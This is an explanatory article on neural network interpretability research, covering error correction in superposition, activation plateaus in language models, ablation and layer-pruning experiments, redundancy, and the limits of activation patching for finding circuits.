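An active network leaks into the inactive ones through the neurons they share. The typical size of this leak is √(zd/D), where the active signal has size 1. In the next layer, the leaked activity in all the inactive networks can flow back into the active ones. Each of about T networks contributes a squared error of zd/D times the fraction of neurons that two networks share, which is about d/D. The total squared error is therefore about zTd²/D². This error first appears in the second layer, so it would not show up in an experiment with a single layer of computation.

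If nothing suppressed the leaks, errors would grow by a factor of about √(Td/D) per layer, which is more than 1 whenever the small networks have more neurons in total than the large one. The flat part of the ReLU prevents most of this growth. If every small network has a slightly negative bias, a weak leak into an inactive network leaves its neurons at 0, so errors pass only through neurons that an active network is using.

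Take 5,000 networks of 10 neurons each, packed into layers of 10,000 neurons, with two networks active at a time. Without suppression, errors would more than double in each layer and be about 1,400 times as large after nine more layers. With suppression, the error in an active network is about 0.1 in the second layer and 0.3 in the tenth, because independent errors from successive layers still add up by the square-root law. (These figures ignore constant factors.)

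Even the worst errors stay small only if T is not much larger than D²/(z²d²), apart from logarithmic factors. Since each layer of a small network has d² weights and each layer of the large one has D², the small networks can't have more weights in total than the large one. This agrees with Adler and Shavit's conclusion that the number of weights is a good guide to the number of features a network can compute.

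The argument also gives a reason to doubt that deep networks rely on dense circuits like the one Newgas found. A connection that carries a signal also carries noise, so a computation that uses all the neurons picks up noise from all of them. Newgas's network had only one layer and received clean inputs, so this problem didn't arise. But there could be other ways to suppress noise, so the argument doesn't rule out dense circuits in general.

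### Plateaus in language models

If a language model corrects errors, a small disturbance to its activations should fade in later layers. A larger one should persist, especially if it resembles a real feature. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) tested this in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* on six open models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters.

They took the residual stream after an early layer and rotated it by a chosen angle towards some direction, keeping its length the same. They then ran the rest of the model and measured how far the stream had moved near the end. It hardly moved for small angles but moved a lot for larger ones. The range of angles over which it hardly moves is called an activation plateau. They defined the plateau's edge as the angle at which the response passed a threshold. To set the threshold, they found the largest response for each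 of two test directions and took half of the smaller one.

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so the experiment needed candidates. The main ones came from pairs of texts that differ in one respect, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". The average difference in activations across such pairs gives a candidate direction for gender. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim made 33 of these directions, including ones for wealth, tense, French and Python. Pushing the model far enough towards both poverty and femininity made it continue a neutral sentence with a story about a homeless woman, so these directions at least affect the text in the expected way.

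However, a model can be sensitive to a direction that isn't a feature. To test whether candidate directions are features, researchers can measure whether the model is more sensitive to them than to mixtures of them. Interference usually consists of small amounts of many features, so a correction step that works on each feature separately should suppress a disturbance of a given size more when it is spread over two features than when it is concentrated in one.

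The exponent p measures this difference. For two perpendicular directions, let x and y be the parts of a disturbance along each, in units of the amount that reaches the edge of the plateau by itself. The mixture then reaches the edge when

x^p + y^p = 1.

If p is 2, this is the equation of a circle. By Pythagoras' theorem, x² + y² is the squared length of the disturbance, so only the size of the disturbance matters, not its direction. If p is above 2, the boundary bulges outwards between the axes, so a mixture of the two directions has to be larger than a disturbance along a single axis to have the same effect. An equal mixture has to be 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times as large. That is about 5% larger for p = 2.3, 12% for p = 3, and 41% if each direction has its own independent threshold, in which case p is infinite.

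Measuring each direction in its own units hides differences in sensitivity, but even with those differences, p = 2 can't single out the features that superposition requires. With unequal sensitivities, the boundary is an ellipse, or its higher-dimensional equivalent, which has no more independent axes than the space has dimensions, while superposition requires more features than dimensions. A mixture that includes a very sensitive direction would also have more effect than a pure but less sensitive feature.

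The results for Gemma-2-9B, the model they studied most closely, were:

| Type of direction | Median p | Mean p (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between matched texts | 2.30 | 2.42 (2.29–2.62) |
| Found by a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to split activations into features | 2.19 | 2.28 (2.14–2.47) |
| Found by searching for large downstream effects | 2.16 | 2.21 (2.01–2.42) |
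| Differences between unrelated texts | 2.02 | 2.05 (2.00–2.10) |
| Directions in which activations vary most | 1.97 | 2.03 (1.94–2.12) |
| Random | 2.02 | 2.03 (2.00–2.07) |

The exponent p for the main candidates was about 2.3 across the six models, and its mean stayed between 2.24 and 2.63 when Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim changed the model, the layers, the source of the texts or the measure of the response. The most useful control is the differences between unrelated texts, which come from the same kind of averaging but from pairs with no contrast in common. Their exponent was close to 2, so subtracting activations doesn't by itself produce the higher values. When the researchers gradually rotated the main candidates towards random directions, p fell steadily from about 2.4 to 2.0.

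The results are consistent, but the effect is modest, since an exponent of 2.3 means that an equal mixture has to be only about 5% larger. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim argue that the true features probably have higher exponents, because their candidates only approximate them. They checked this in a small artificial network with 1,024 neurons and between 4,096 and 16,384 known features. Its activation function is nearly flat around zero, which suppresses weak signals. The true features had exponents of 3 to 3.4. For directions that matched them only roughly, with a cosine similarity of 0.8, the exponent fell to between 2.3 and 2.6, close to the values in the language models.

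The artificial network shows that the test can detect feature-by-feature correction where it exists, but not that every exponent above 2 comes from such correction. The network has only two layers, its weights are random apart from two fitted scale factors, and the language models don't use its activation function. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim attach little importance to its exact values.

### Other explanations for the plateaus

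A plateau alone is weak evidence of error correction, because training might make a model robust to small changes for other reasons. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim accept this but point out that general robustness wouldn't explain why the candidate features differ from the controls.

They also suggest that normal activations might lie on a curved surface with fewer dimensions than the full space, and that later layers push stray activations back towards it. The model would then correct errors without treating features as fixed directions. In the simplest version of this idea, the model is especially sensitive to any direction along which activations normally vary. The controls are evidence against that version, because such directions had exponents near 2. But the controls don't rule out a more complicated surface on which contrasts such as male and female are special.

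The disturbances were also artificial. A model that resists them may handle its own interference the same way, but the experiment didn't measure that interference or identify the components that reduce it. A plateau differs from the compensation that sometimes follows an ablation, since an ablation can remove a component's whole contribution.

A high exponent isn't enough to identify a feature either. In preliminary experiments, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim searched for the directions with the highest exponents and found some that didn't otherwise behave like features. They concluded that an exponent above 2 seems to be necessary for a direction to be a feature, but not sufficient. It is hard to establish even that it's necessary in a language model, because that requires knowing some of the true features and measuring their exponents.

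## How much can be removed or disturbed before the network fails?

In the network that adds modulo 23, removing any one neuron leaves every answer unchanged. The margin predicts how many components can be removed before an answer changes. Suppose 100 components each add 1 to the margin, while something the experiment doesn't alter, such as the token's starting vector, contributes 40 toward the rival answer. The margin is then 60, and each removal lowers it by 1, so the answer is still right after 59 removals and wrong after 61.

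If each removal lowers the margin by 1 on every input, the accuracy after k removals is the share of inputs whose margin was above k. When nearly all inputs have margins close to 60, accuracy stays flat until about 60 removals and then drops suddenly. When the margins are widely spread, accuracy declines from the start.

The table gives the share of wrong answers after random removals in three versions of this network. In the first two, all components contribute equally on average, with errors of typical size 1. These errors are independent in one version and have a correlation of 0.1 in the other. The third version has no errors, but one component contributes 70 and the other 99 share the remaining 30.

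| Components removed | Equal, independent errors | Equal, correlated errors | One large component |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | practically none | 3% | 0% |
| 20 | practically none | 7% | 20% |
| 40 | 0.5% | 16% | 40% |
| 50 | 8% | 28% | 50% |
| 60 | 50% | 50% | 60% |
| 80 | practically all | 99.6% | 80% |

Correlated errors make performance decline gradually instead of suddenly as damage increases, because a shared error raises or lowers many contributions at once, which spreads out the margins. If the network has one large component, whether it fails depends entirely on whether the experimenter happens to remove or disturb that component.

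Someone who knew which component that was could break the network by deleting it alone. Targeted removal can also do more harm than random removal when components contribute equally on average. With independent errors, removing the roughly 27 components that helped most on a typical input would be enough to make the network fail on that input. But if the errors are unrelated between inputs, those 27 are no more helpful than the others on the next input, so removing them does only as much harm as removing 27 at random.

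### Neurons and attention heads

In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) deleted units from three kinds of image network, the largest with 50 layers. They set more and more units to zero, in ten random orders, and measured accuracy on the training images. Networks trained on shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise, lost accuracy after fewer deletions than networks trained on the true labels. Among 200 networks trained on the same true labels, the five that did best on new images withstood deletion better than the five that did worst.

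Mean ablation, which sets a unit to its average activation, did more damage in these networks than setting the unit to zero, so it isn't always the less damaging method.

Units that responded mainly to one class of image were no more important than the rest. The correlation between a unit's selectivity and the harm from deleting it was only 0.095 in a small network that read handwritten digits, and −0.428 in an 11-layer network. *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion* (2018), Morcos and Barrett's summary for general readers, uses the example of "cat neurons", which are easier to interpret than other neurons but no more important.

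In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, published a year later, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) removed attention heads from a translation model and from BERT, an early language model. In the part of the translation model that processes the source sentence, only 8 of the 96 heads made a statistically significant difference when removed individually, and removing 4 of those improved the translations. They then removed heads from across each model, starting with those that seemed least important. The translation model could lose 20% of its heads and BERT 40% before performance dropped sharply.

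These percentages are for removal in a favourable order, not random damage. Most of the model's layers could function with only their best head. But leaving just one head in the last layer that carries information from the source sentence to the translation lowered the model's score on BLEU, a measure of translation quality, by 13.56 points from 36.05.

Michel and colleagues repeated the experiment during the training of a smaller translation model. In the earliest stages, performance fell in proportion to the number of heads removed. From the tenth pass through the data, the model could lose up to 40% of its heads and keep 85–90% of its score, so these heads became expendable only as it learned.

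### Whole layers

Language models can also lose some entire layers before they fail. In *Understanding Performance Collapse in Layer-Pruned Large Language Models via Decision Representation Transitions* (2026), Shi, Liu and colleagues took three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and repeatedly removed whichever layer changed the residual stream least. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions held up through the first removals and then collapsed.

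To see why, they applied the model's final readout to the stream after every layer and calculated the average margin. In the intact Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, the margin was negative until about layer 18 and positive afterwards. In Qwen3 4B, which tolerated fewer removals, it became positive only around layer 30 of 36. Across models and tasks, the later the margin became positive, the smaller the share of layers that could be removed tended to be (correlation −0.96).

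Shi, Liu and colleagues conclude that a pruned model fails when it no longer has enough layers for the correct answer to take the lead. Layers don't contribute equally to this lead, or margin. Early layers prepare the input for later ones, so removing them can do much more harm than their direct effect on the margin would suggest. Further training widened the margin of a Llama model that had lost 12 layers, but couldn't restore a positive margin after 13 or 14 were removed.

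The correlation is less decisive than it looks because the method removed mostly late layers first, so a model with few layers after the turning point would run out of them sooner, whatever caused the collapse. However, removing layers one at a time also provides evidence. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) reports that removing an early layer from Llama 3.1 8B lowered accuracy on a common-sense test by up to 30 percentage points, while removing a middle or late layer made almost no difference.

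### Which abilities go first

Multiple-choice tests are a lenient measure of damage, since the model only has to rank a few given answers. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) removed single layers from three models and asked them to solve school maths problems, write code and summarise news articles. The summaries mostly stayed about as good, but maths and code got much worse when certain layers were missing. These layers differed between models.

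Long answers give a model more opportunities to go wrong. If each of 100 tokens has a 99% chance of being right, independently of the others, the whole answer is right only 37% of the time. But answer length doesn't fully explain the losses. Shrestha and colleagues also set 200 short sums, such as (7 + 5) − 6, and checked only the first token of each answer. Removing layers near the middle of Llama still caused many more errors. Removing layer 23 from Qwen made it produce code with unbalanced brackets much more often.

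Retraining restores some abilities more easily than others. Removing several layers from a Llama model cut its score on school maths from 79.3% to 0.9%. Shrestha and colleagues then retrained all the remaining weights on the original model's solutions to similar problems, which raised the score to 51.5%. In a separate test, a Llama model with a quarter of its layers removed recovered about 90% of its original performance on classification tasks, but only 63% on tasks that required writing an answer.

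Removing neurons instead of layers reduces performance in a similar pattern. In *Exploring the Limits of Pruning* (2026), models for maths and code got only slightly worse at low levels of pruning. At moderate levels they also began to have trouble ending their answers.

So the abilities most at risk seem to be exact, step-by-step ones. An average over easier tests can hide their loss almost completely.

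### Weights a model can't do without

Models can often work without a large share of their individual weights. Jaiswal and colleagues found in 2023 that 30–50% of the weights in pretrained transformers can be removed without retraining the model, if the smallest are removed first (cited in Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026, *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*).

A few weights are exceptions, and removing them can ruin a model. Yu and colleagues identified these "super weights" in several models, and Subramanian and colleagues later set them to zero. In OLMo-7B, which has 7 billion weights, this raised perplexity from 9.59 to 42,024. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely ones. Accuracy on a multiple-choice science test fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%, so someone who looked at that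 test alone would have thought the damage was moderate.

A weight's size isn't enough to identify it as one of these. When Subramanian and colleagues zeroed the largest weights in five other models, there was no measurable effect.

Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, found small sets of critical neurons in 21 language models. They ranked neurons by how strongly noise in the input changed their activations, then silenced them in that order until perplexity had risen at least tenfold, which took between 3 and 45 neurons. In three models with 70 billion parameters or more, silencing up to 1,000 random neurons raised perplexity only gradually. *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* (2025) reports the same contrast in LLaVA, a model that handles both images and text. Silencing four chosen neurons was enough to ruin the model, while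 silencing four others at random had almost no effect.

Even these critical neurons can be redundant. Qin and colleagues silenced every combination of the four they had found in Llama 3.2 1B. Perplexity was 18 in the intact model and stayed below 25 with any three silenced, but it rose to 1.6 million with all four silenced. Any one of the four could therefore keep the model working, so removing neurons one at a time would not have revealed their importance.

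The damage probably spreads so widely because many components depend on the same few values. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces how such values arise. One or two early layers write a few enormous numbers into the residual stream at the first token, almost regardless of what that token is, and the numbers stay there until a late layer cancels them. Each layer in between rescales the stream before reading it. This shrinks everything else at that position to almost nothing, so the layer reads nearly the same vector there for every text. Sun and colleagues say these vectors work like extra parameters of the model.

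Many attention heads direct much of their attention to this first token, which researchers call an attention sink. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) removed what the MLP layers write at the first token where the enormous values emerge, and the sinks disappeared at every depth. Subramanian and colleagues credit Yu and colleagues with tracing such values to super weights. Removing a super weight could therefore disturb many heads in the same way at once. Their errors would be strongly correlated, so summing the outputs of more heads would not cancel them.

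This weakness partly reflects how engineers design the models. Sun and colleagues trained models of 7 billion parameters that rescaled the stream in different ways. The largest activation fell from 3,818 to between 92 and 520, while perplexity stayed at or slightly below the original 10.1. The researchers didn't test whether the redesigned models would fail without certain other weights or neurons.

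The damage from removing a part may depend on how many later components rely on it and whether they can get the same information elsewhere. The translation model's weak layer fits this description, because everything the model writes depends on information from the source sentence. This may predict the damage better than the idea that models store content redundantly but rely on fragile shared infrastructure, which fits the evidence only roughly. The four neurons in Llama count as infrastructure but back each other up, while some layers that a model needs for arithmetic have no adequate replacement.

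### When removing the "best" heads does no harm

Deleting components can also test whether researchers have ranked them sensibly. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, ran this test on Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in about 30 million cells. Biologists hope to learn from its 324 attention heads which genes control which others. Kendiukhov ranked the heads by how well their attention matched a database of known gene regulation, then removed some of them and used the model's attention to predict which genes change when another gene is suppressed. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

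| Heads removed | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.704 |
| Top 5 | 0.704 |
| Top 20 | 0.703 |
| Top 50 | 0.701 |
| 20 at random | 0.697 |
| Bottom 5 | 0.706 |

Removing 50 top-ranked heads changed the score by 0.003, which was not statistically significant. Removing 20 random heads lowered it by a small but clearly significant 0.007. The ranking therefore identifies heads whose attention looks like gene regulation rather than heads that the prediction depends on. However, removing the top-ranked heads changed the model's raw outputs 23 times as much as removing the same number of random heads.

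Kendiukhov interprets the result as redundancy distributed across the network, but part of it may have a simpler explanation. The starting score of 0.704 matches the score Kendiukhov obtained from attention in layer 13. If the deletion experiments also read the score from that layer, removing anything after it couldn't change the score. Removing all the heads in layer 14 did leave the score at exactly 0.704. The signs of gene regulation were strongest in late layers, so the top 50 heads may include many from after layer 13, while a random sample would include more from earlier layers.

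The score is also weak evidence of what the model has learned, because ranking genes by how much their activity varies between cells gave 0.881 without using the model.

### A low error rate and a wrong answer every time

A network can have a tiny average error and still make a mistake on most inputs. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) show this in *Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition* for a layer that computes the AND of every pair of features stored in superposition. They delete nothing, and the only disturbance is interference between features. In one simulation, about 1.1 trillion features share 273,387 dimensions, with 1,024 active at a time. On average, only about 7 in 10²² outputs are wrong, but there are so many pairs that at least one output is wrong in 85% of trials.

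The opposite happened in another simulation with far more features, where all 4,096 trials were free of errors even though the expected number of wrong outputs per trial was about 3 × 10¹⁹. The expected number is that high because of extremely rare trials in which one feature's reading is very far off. Every pair that includes the feature uses the same reading, so a vast number of pairs give wrong outputs at once. An average over any realistic number of trials would almost certainly include none of these cases.

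Li and colleagues distinguish between several standards of reliability, which need different numbers of dimensions. Suppose k of m features are active, where k is much smaller than m. The layer needs about 2k log m dimensions for a typical input to produce no errors, and about twice as many to keep the expected number of errors near zero. Both figures assume the best cutoff between 0 and 1.

If an opponent who knows the features' directions can choose the input, the requirement grows in proportion to k² log m. The opponent can pick active features that all interfere with the same reading with the same sign. The interference then grows in proportion to k, rather than √k as it does for random inputs.

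Benchmark accuracy is an average over questions, so a pruned model that loses one percentage point might have become slightly less reliable on everything or have lost one rare ability completely. Someone who relies on a particular answer, or who faces an adversary, therefore needs a test other than average accuracy.

### Why a flat curve doesn't identify the mechanism

As components are deleted, performance can follow the same curve in a network with a lot of unused capacity as in one where many components share the computation. Robustness to deletion is therefore not enough to show that the computation is shared, though people often take it as a sign of this.

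*The Probabilistic Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks in The Continuous Limit* (El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2019) compares two simple networks that both output 1. One averages all its neurons, while the other copies a single neuron and ignores the rest. If each neuron fails with probability p, the average output falls by p in both networks, but the second network's output varies much more between trials. With 100 neurons and p = 20%, the averaging network outputs about 0.8 in every trial, give or take 0.04, while the other outputs 1 in about four trials out of five and 0 in the rest.

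Accuracy curves can be just as ambiguous. Suppose a network has four identical components, any one of which is enough to give the right answer, and 96 that do nothing. It is wrong 0.1% of the time after 20 random removals, 2% after 40 and 6% after 50. The network with equal contributions and independent errors was almost never wrong after 20 removals, and was wrong 0.5% of the time after 40 and 8% after 50. These curves would be hard to tell apart in a real experiment, even though the first network has four copies of an exact contribution and the second averages a hundred noisy ones.

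The order of removal can completely hide whether a network has idle components or components that all contribute equally. If 60 components are idle and the other 40 are all essential, a researcher who removes the least important ones first will see steady performance through 60 removals and then a collapse. A network whose components contribute equally, and which can lose any 60 of them before failing, gives the same result.

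Morcos and colleagues explained their results partly by unused capacity. A network that finds a general rule needs less of its capacity than one that memorises every example, so a random deletion is less likely to hit something important. The researchers also tested networks trained with dropout, a method that switches off random units during training. Dropout networks that had memorised shuffled labels withstood deletions up to roughly the fraction of units switched off in training, then quickly lost accuracy. Morcos and colleagues suggest that such a network could make just enough copies of its information to withstand dropout.

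Recording both margin and accuracy would help distinguish these explanations. If many components contribute equally, the average margin shrinks from the first removal, and repeated random removals have similar effects. Removing an idle component leaves the margin unchanged. In the layer-pruning experiments of Shi, Liu and colleagues, the margin could shrink even when the model still chose the right option, which suggests that at least some of the expendable layers had contributed to the answer.

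## Why can removing one component show almost no effect?

When Michel and colleagues removed heads one at a time from part of a translation model, most of the removals made no significant difference. Perhaps those heads do nothing useful. But a head can also contribute to every translation and still seem unimportant, because the remaining heads are enough without it. This can happen even if every other component carries on exactly as before. (In language models some components change their output in response to damage, which is a separate complication.)

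### Removing an input from an AND, an OR and a sum

In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) distinguish three ways a component can combine inputs from two others, and build each one in a toy transformer. If each input is 1 and x is their sum, ReLU(x − 1) computes an AND, and 1 − ReLU(1 − x) computes an OR. Their third type, the ADDER, outputs the sum of its inputs, which are 1 and 1.5 in their example.

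| Gate | Both inputs | Only the first | Only the second | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| ADDER | 2.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 |

Removing one input from the AND does as much damage as removing both. Removing one input from the OR doesn't change the output, even though the output depends entirely on the two inputs together. Removing one input from the sum lowers the output by that input's share.

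Activation patching can run in two directions. Noising copies activations from an altered prompt into the normal run, where both inputs are present. Denoising copies activations from the normal run into the altered one, where both inputs are missing. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that noising finds both inputs of an AND but misses those of an OR, because the other input is still present. Denoising finds both inputs of an OR but misses those of an AND, because the other input is still missing. Chen and colleagues show that both directions find all the inputs of a sum.

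Most methods for finding circuits use noising. Some test one connection at a time and permanently discard any that seem unimportant. When two inputs feed an OR, such a method discards whichever input it tests first and then finds the other essential, so its result depends on the order of testing. Faster methods use gradients to estimate each connection's effect while the rest of the network stays intact, so they miss both inputs.

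Chen and colleagues looked for all three gates in GPT-2 small, an early language model, using the task of naming who receives the milk. They labelled a connection AND if they found it only by noising, OR if they found it only by denoising, and ADDER if they found it by both. Then they removed one or two connections into the same component. Removing two AND connections did about as much harm as removing one, while removing two ADDER connections did much more harm than removing one. Removing one OR connection did little, but that follows almost directly from how they chose those connections.

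The OR connections into a component nearly always came from heads with the same function, and the AND connections from heads with different functions, as we would expect from the labels. The ADDER gates contributed most to the output. However, the labels depend on how many connections are kept in each direction. If the noising list is much longer than the other, some ADDER gates are labelled as ANDs. Chen and colleagues kept the lists equal in length, which reduces this problem but doesn't guarantee that every label is right.

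### How a threshold hides a contribution

A model's top answer is the token with the highest logit, so even when components' contributions simply add up, removing one changes the answer only if another token's logit becomes the highest. Suppose again that 100 components each add 1 to the correct token's margin over its rival, and that a fixed amount of 40 favours the rival. Removing one component lowers the margin by exactly its contribution, from 60 to 59, but the correct token still has the highest logit, so accuracy doesn't change.

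If an experimenter records only whether the answer is right, this sum looks like a gate that needs at least 41 of its 100 inputs. If the fixed amount favouring the rival were 99.5, the right answer would need all 100 components, and the sum would look like an AND gate. If it were 0.5, any one component would be enough, and the sum would look like an OR gate.

With the original 40, patching one component in either direction doesn't change accuracy. Noising it leaves 99, more than the 41 needed, and denoising it restores only 1. Patching in both directions therefore finds every input of a sum only if the measure changes with the sum, as the margin does.

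Probabilities act as a softer threshold, since a change in the margin barely moves them when the margin is already large.

Mueller (2024) points out in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that researchers often add a threshold of their own, keeping only components whose effect exceeds some minimum. In the example, each of the 100 components accounts for 1.7% of the margin, so a researcher who ignored effects below 2% would discard them all, although nothing else supports the correct answer. Ablation measures every contribution correctly here, and only the thresholds make the components seem less important than they are.

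### Eleven votes to nil

Philosophers call the underlying problem overdetermination, which means that an outcome has more causes than it needs. A simple test of causation is whether the outcome would have been different without the supposed cause. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, no single vote passes this test, which seems to imply nobody's vote caused the victory.

Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* solves this by counting a vote as a cause if it would decide the result after some other votes had changed. The vote's responsibility is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other votes that must change to make it decisive. In the 11–0 election, five other voters would have to switch to make the result 6–5, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6. In a 6–5 election, every winning vote is already decisive, so each has a responsibility of 1.

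The same calculation works for components. An input to an AND has a responsibility of 1, and an input to an OR with n inputs has a responsibility of 1/n. In the network with a margin of 60, removing a component eliminates the lead only if 59 others have already been removed, so each component's responsibility is 1/60. Chockler and Halpern suggest using responsibility to measure fault tolerance. For example, if a system needs only one of its three parts, each part has a responsibility of 1/3, and the system survives the loss of any two.

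The result depends on what counts as a change. A voter who switches sides reduces the majority by two, while one who abstains reduces it by one. If voters could only abstain, ten of the eleven would have to abstain before the last vote was decisive, so each voter's responsibility would be 1/11. Similarly, replacing a component's activation with one from a prompt with the opposite answer will often move the margin further than replacing it with an average.

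Responsibility also leaves out the size of a component's contribution, which the margin does measure. It measures only how close the component is to being decisive. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) describes an election in which one voter controls 1,000 votes, which may be split, and another controls a single vote. The single vote has a responsibility of 1/2 because one change, splitting the 1,000 votes evenly, would make it decisive.

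Mueller applies overdetermination to neural networks. Suppose two neurons can each raise a later neuron's activation almost to its maximum. Removing either one alone barely changes that activation, so tests that remove one neuron at a time miss both. Mueller recommends also activating components on inputs where they are normally inactive, which extends the idea of denoising to cases without matched prompts.

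Mueller concedes that causes in neural networks often add up, in which case each has a measurable effect, and that nobody had yet shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. A year later, Qin and colleagues found four critical neurons in Llama 3.2 1B, any one of which could keep the model working. These neurons are a good candidate for simultaneous overdetermination, but they would not be a clean example if the surviving neurons changed their activity when the others were removed.

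Even without redundancy, removing a component can have no overall effect because the component's own effects cancel out. In an example that Mueller takes from the philosopher Ned Hall, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The boulder caused the hiker to duck, and ducking saved the hiker, but the boulder did not save the hiker, who would have survived if it had never moved. Similarly, a head might strongly affect a neuron that strongly affects the answer, while also triggering something that offsets the neuron's effect.

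### When effects don't add up

Removing two components together can distinguish these gates. The interaction between two components is the effect of removing both, minus the sum of the effects of removing each one alone. In the OR, removing either component alone has an effect of 0 and removing both has an effect of 1, so the interaction is +1. In the AND, all three effects are 1, so the interaction is −1, and in the sum the interaction is 0.

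A positive interaction suggests that components can substitute for each other. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) describes a search for such backups, which looks for components whose removal matters more once a set of important components has been removed. A negative interaction suggests that the components' contributions overlap, so removing either one does some of the same damage.

Interaction also explains the difference between noising and denoising. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) treat everything that bypasses a component as its partner. The denoising effect minus the noising effect then equals the interaction between the component and this partner. (They define this interaction with the opposite sign.) They prove that the interaction is zero if the later layers respond additively to changes in the component and its partner. Otherwise,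 its maximum size depends on how far the altered prompt moves each of them and on how nonlinear the later layers are.

The choice of prompts therefore matters. When the two prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, noising and denoising ranked the heads of GPT-2 small almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.996. On the task with names, the correlation was 0.919 when the altered prompt swapped the names and 0.509 when it used different names. In the larger GPT-2 medium, the correlation with different names was only 0.15.

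Vaidyanathan and colleagues also tested 129 artificial transformers, each compiled from a known program. Researchers use transformers of this type to evaluate circuit-finding methods. In 99 of the 129, the interaction was zero for every component and pair of inputs. A method could therefore do well on this benchmark without being able to handle the interactions in a trained model.

Removing more components can do less damage. In GPT-2 small, ablating all 144 heads lowered the logit gap between the correct and incorrect names by 3.68 on average, less than ablating only the 26 heads of the known circuit did. Some of the other 118 heads must therefore reduce this gap, at least when those 26 are ablated.

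Some features in Geneformer, the transformer trained on gene activity, seem to make overlapping contributions. In *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, Kendiukhov (2026) used sparse autoencoders to find features and studied eight groups of three, with one feature each from layers 0, 5 and 11. In seven groups, all three features related to the same biological process. Kendiukhov removed one, two or all three features by setting them to zero in 200 cells, then measured the changes in layer 17. On average, removing two features together had 0.74 times the summed effect of removing each alone, and removing three together had 0.59 times the sum. Of 5,000 measured effects of removing all three, 94.1% were below the sum and 0.14% were above it.

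These results are evidence against redundancy among the three features, although Kendiukhov interprets them as showing it. If the features were interchangeable, removing one would do little damage and removing all three would do a lot, so the ratio would be above 1. Kendiukhov also concludes that the network has no gates that need several of these features at once, but the results don't rule out such gates. An AND of three features would have a ratio of 1/3, because removing any one of them would do all the damage. A simpler explanation is that the feature in layer 0 acts partly through the features in layers 5 and 11, so removing those as well repeats some of the damage.

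The ratios might also result from how the effects were measured. Kendiukhov reported them as Cohen's d, a mean change divided by a standard deviation, but didn't specify which standard deviation. If it is the standard deviation of the change across cells, then even effects that add perfectly can give a ratio below 1. For three equal effects that vary independently, removing all three would triple the mean change but multiply its standard deviation by only √3, so the ratio would be 1/√3, or 0.58. For pairs it would be 1/√2, or 0.71. These values are close to the measured 0.59 and 0.74, so the ratios are weak evidence of overlap unless the raw changes show the same pattern.

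### All 4,096 subsets of twelve neurons

The interpretability company Goodfire removed 18 neurons from a language model, which then answered a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Simba" instead of "Scar". *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) followed up on this demonstration in smaller language models, using groups of 12 neurons. A group of that size has 4,096 subsets, few enough that the study could test them all.

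Yavuz used questions with two steps, such as who killed the father of the main character in *The Lion King*. To answer "Scar", a model first has to work out that the main character is Simba. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from the simpler question of who the main character is. Across three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, this raised the logit of the intermediate answer above that of the final answer in 28 of 32 cases, compared with none when Yavuz replaced 12 random neurons.

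The full group was rarely necessary. Four or fewer neurons were enough in 21 of the 28 cases, and a single neuron was enough in eight. In 17 cases, two subsets that shared no neurons could each change the answer.

Two separate subsets that each change the answer need not be separate mechanisms, and the measurements look more like a sum of individual neurons' effects. In a typical case, adding up these effects and scaling the total down by about a fifth explained 84% to 90% of the variation between subsets, depending on the model. Only about 1% of pairs had an interaction large enough for Yavuz to detect. A sum can easily produce separate subsets that each change the answer. For example, if the margin is 2.5 and six neurons each lower it by 1, any three of them are enough, and there are ten ways to divide the six into two such groups.

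By this reasoning, separate subsets should be more common when the margin is small. Yavuz found them in 13 of 15 cases with a margin below 4, and in 4 of 13 with a larger margin. This supports the explanation, although Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing the results for one of the models.

Yavuz selected the 12 neurons by their measured or estimated individual effects, which may partly explain the near-additive fit. Two neurons that were perfect substitutes would each have had almost no effect when removed alone, so they probably would not have been selected.

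### Neurons that matter without carrying the answer

Yavuz's other experiment shows the opposite error, in which ablation makes neurons look more informative than they are. Qwen3-0.6B, a 0.6-billion-parameter model, answered two-option questions about capital cities. Yavuz selected 12 neurons based on how much damage setting them to zero did. Zeroing all 12 lowered the margin between the two options by 27%, while zeroing random neurons did almost nothing. The effects of the 12 were almost perfectly additive, and zeroing them also lowered the margin on ten new questions by 24%.

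The model depends on these neurons, but the experiment gives no evidence that they carry information about Paris or any other city. Replacing their activations with values from other capital questions changed the margin by about 1% at most. The activations were nearly the same for every question, with a typical size of 2.53 and a typical variation of 0.12. The neurons supply an almost constant amount, and zeroing them removes it.

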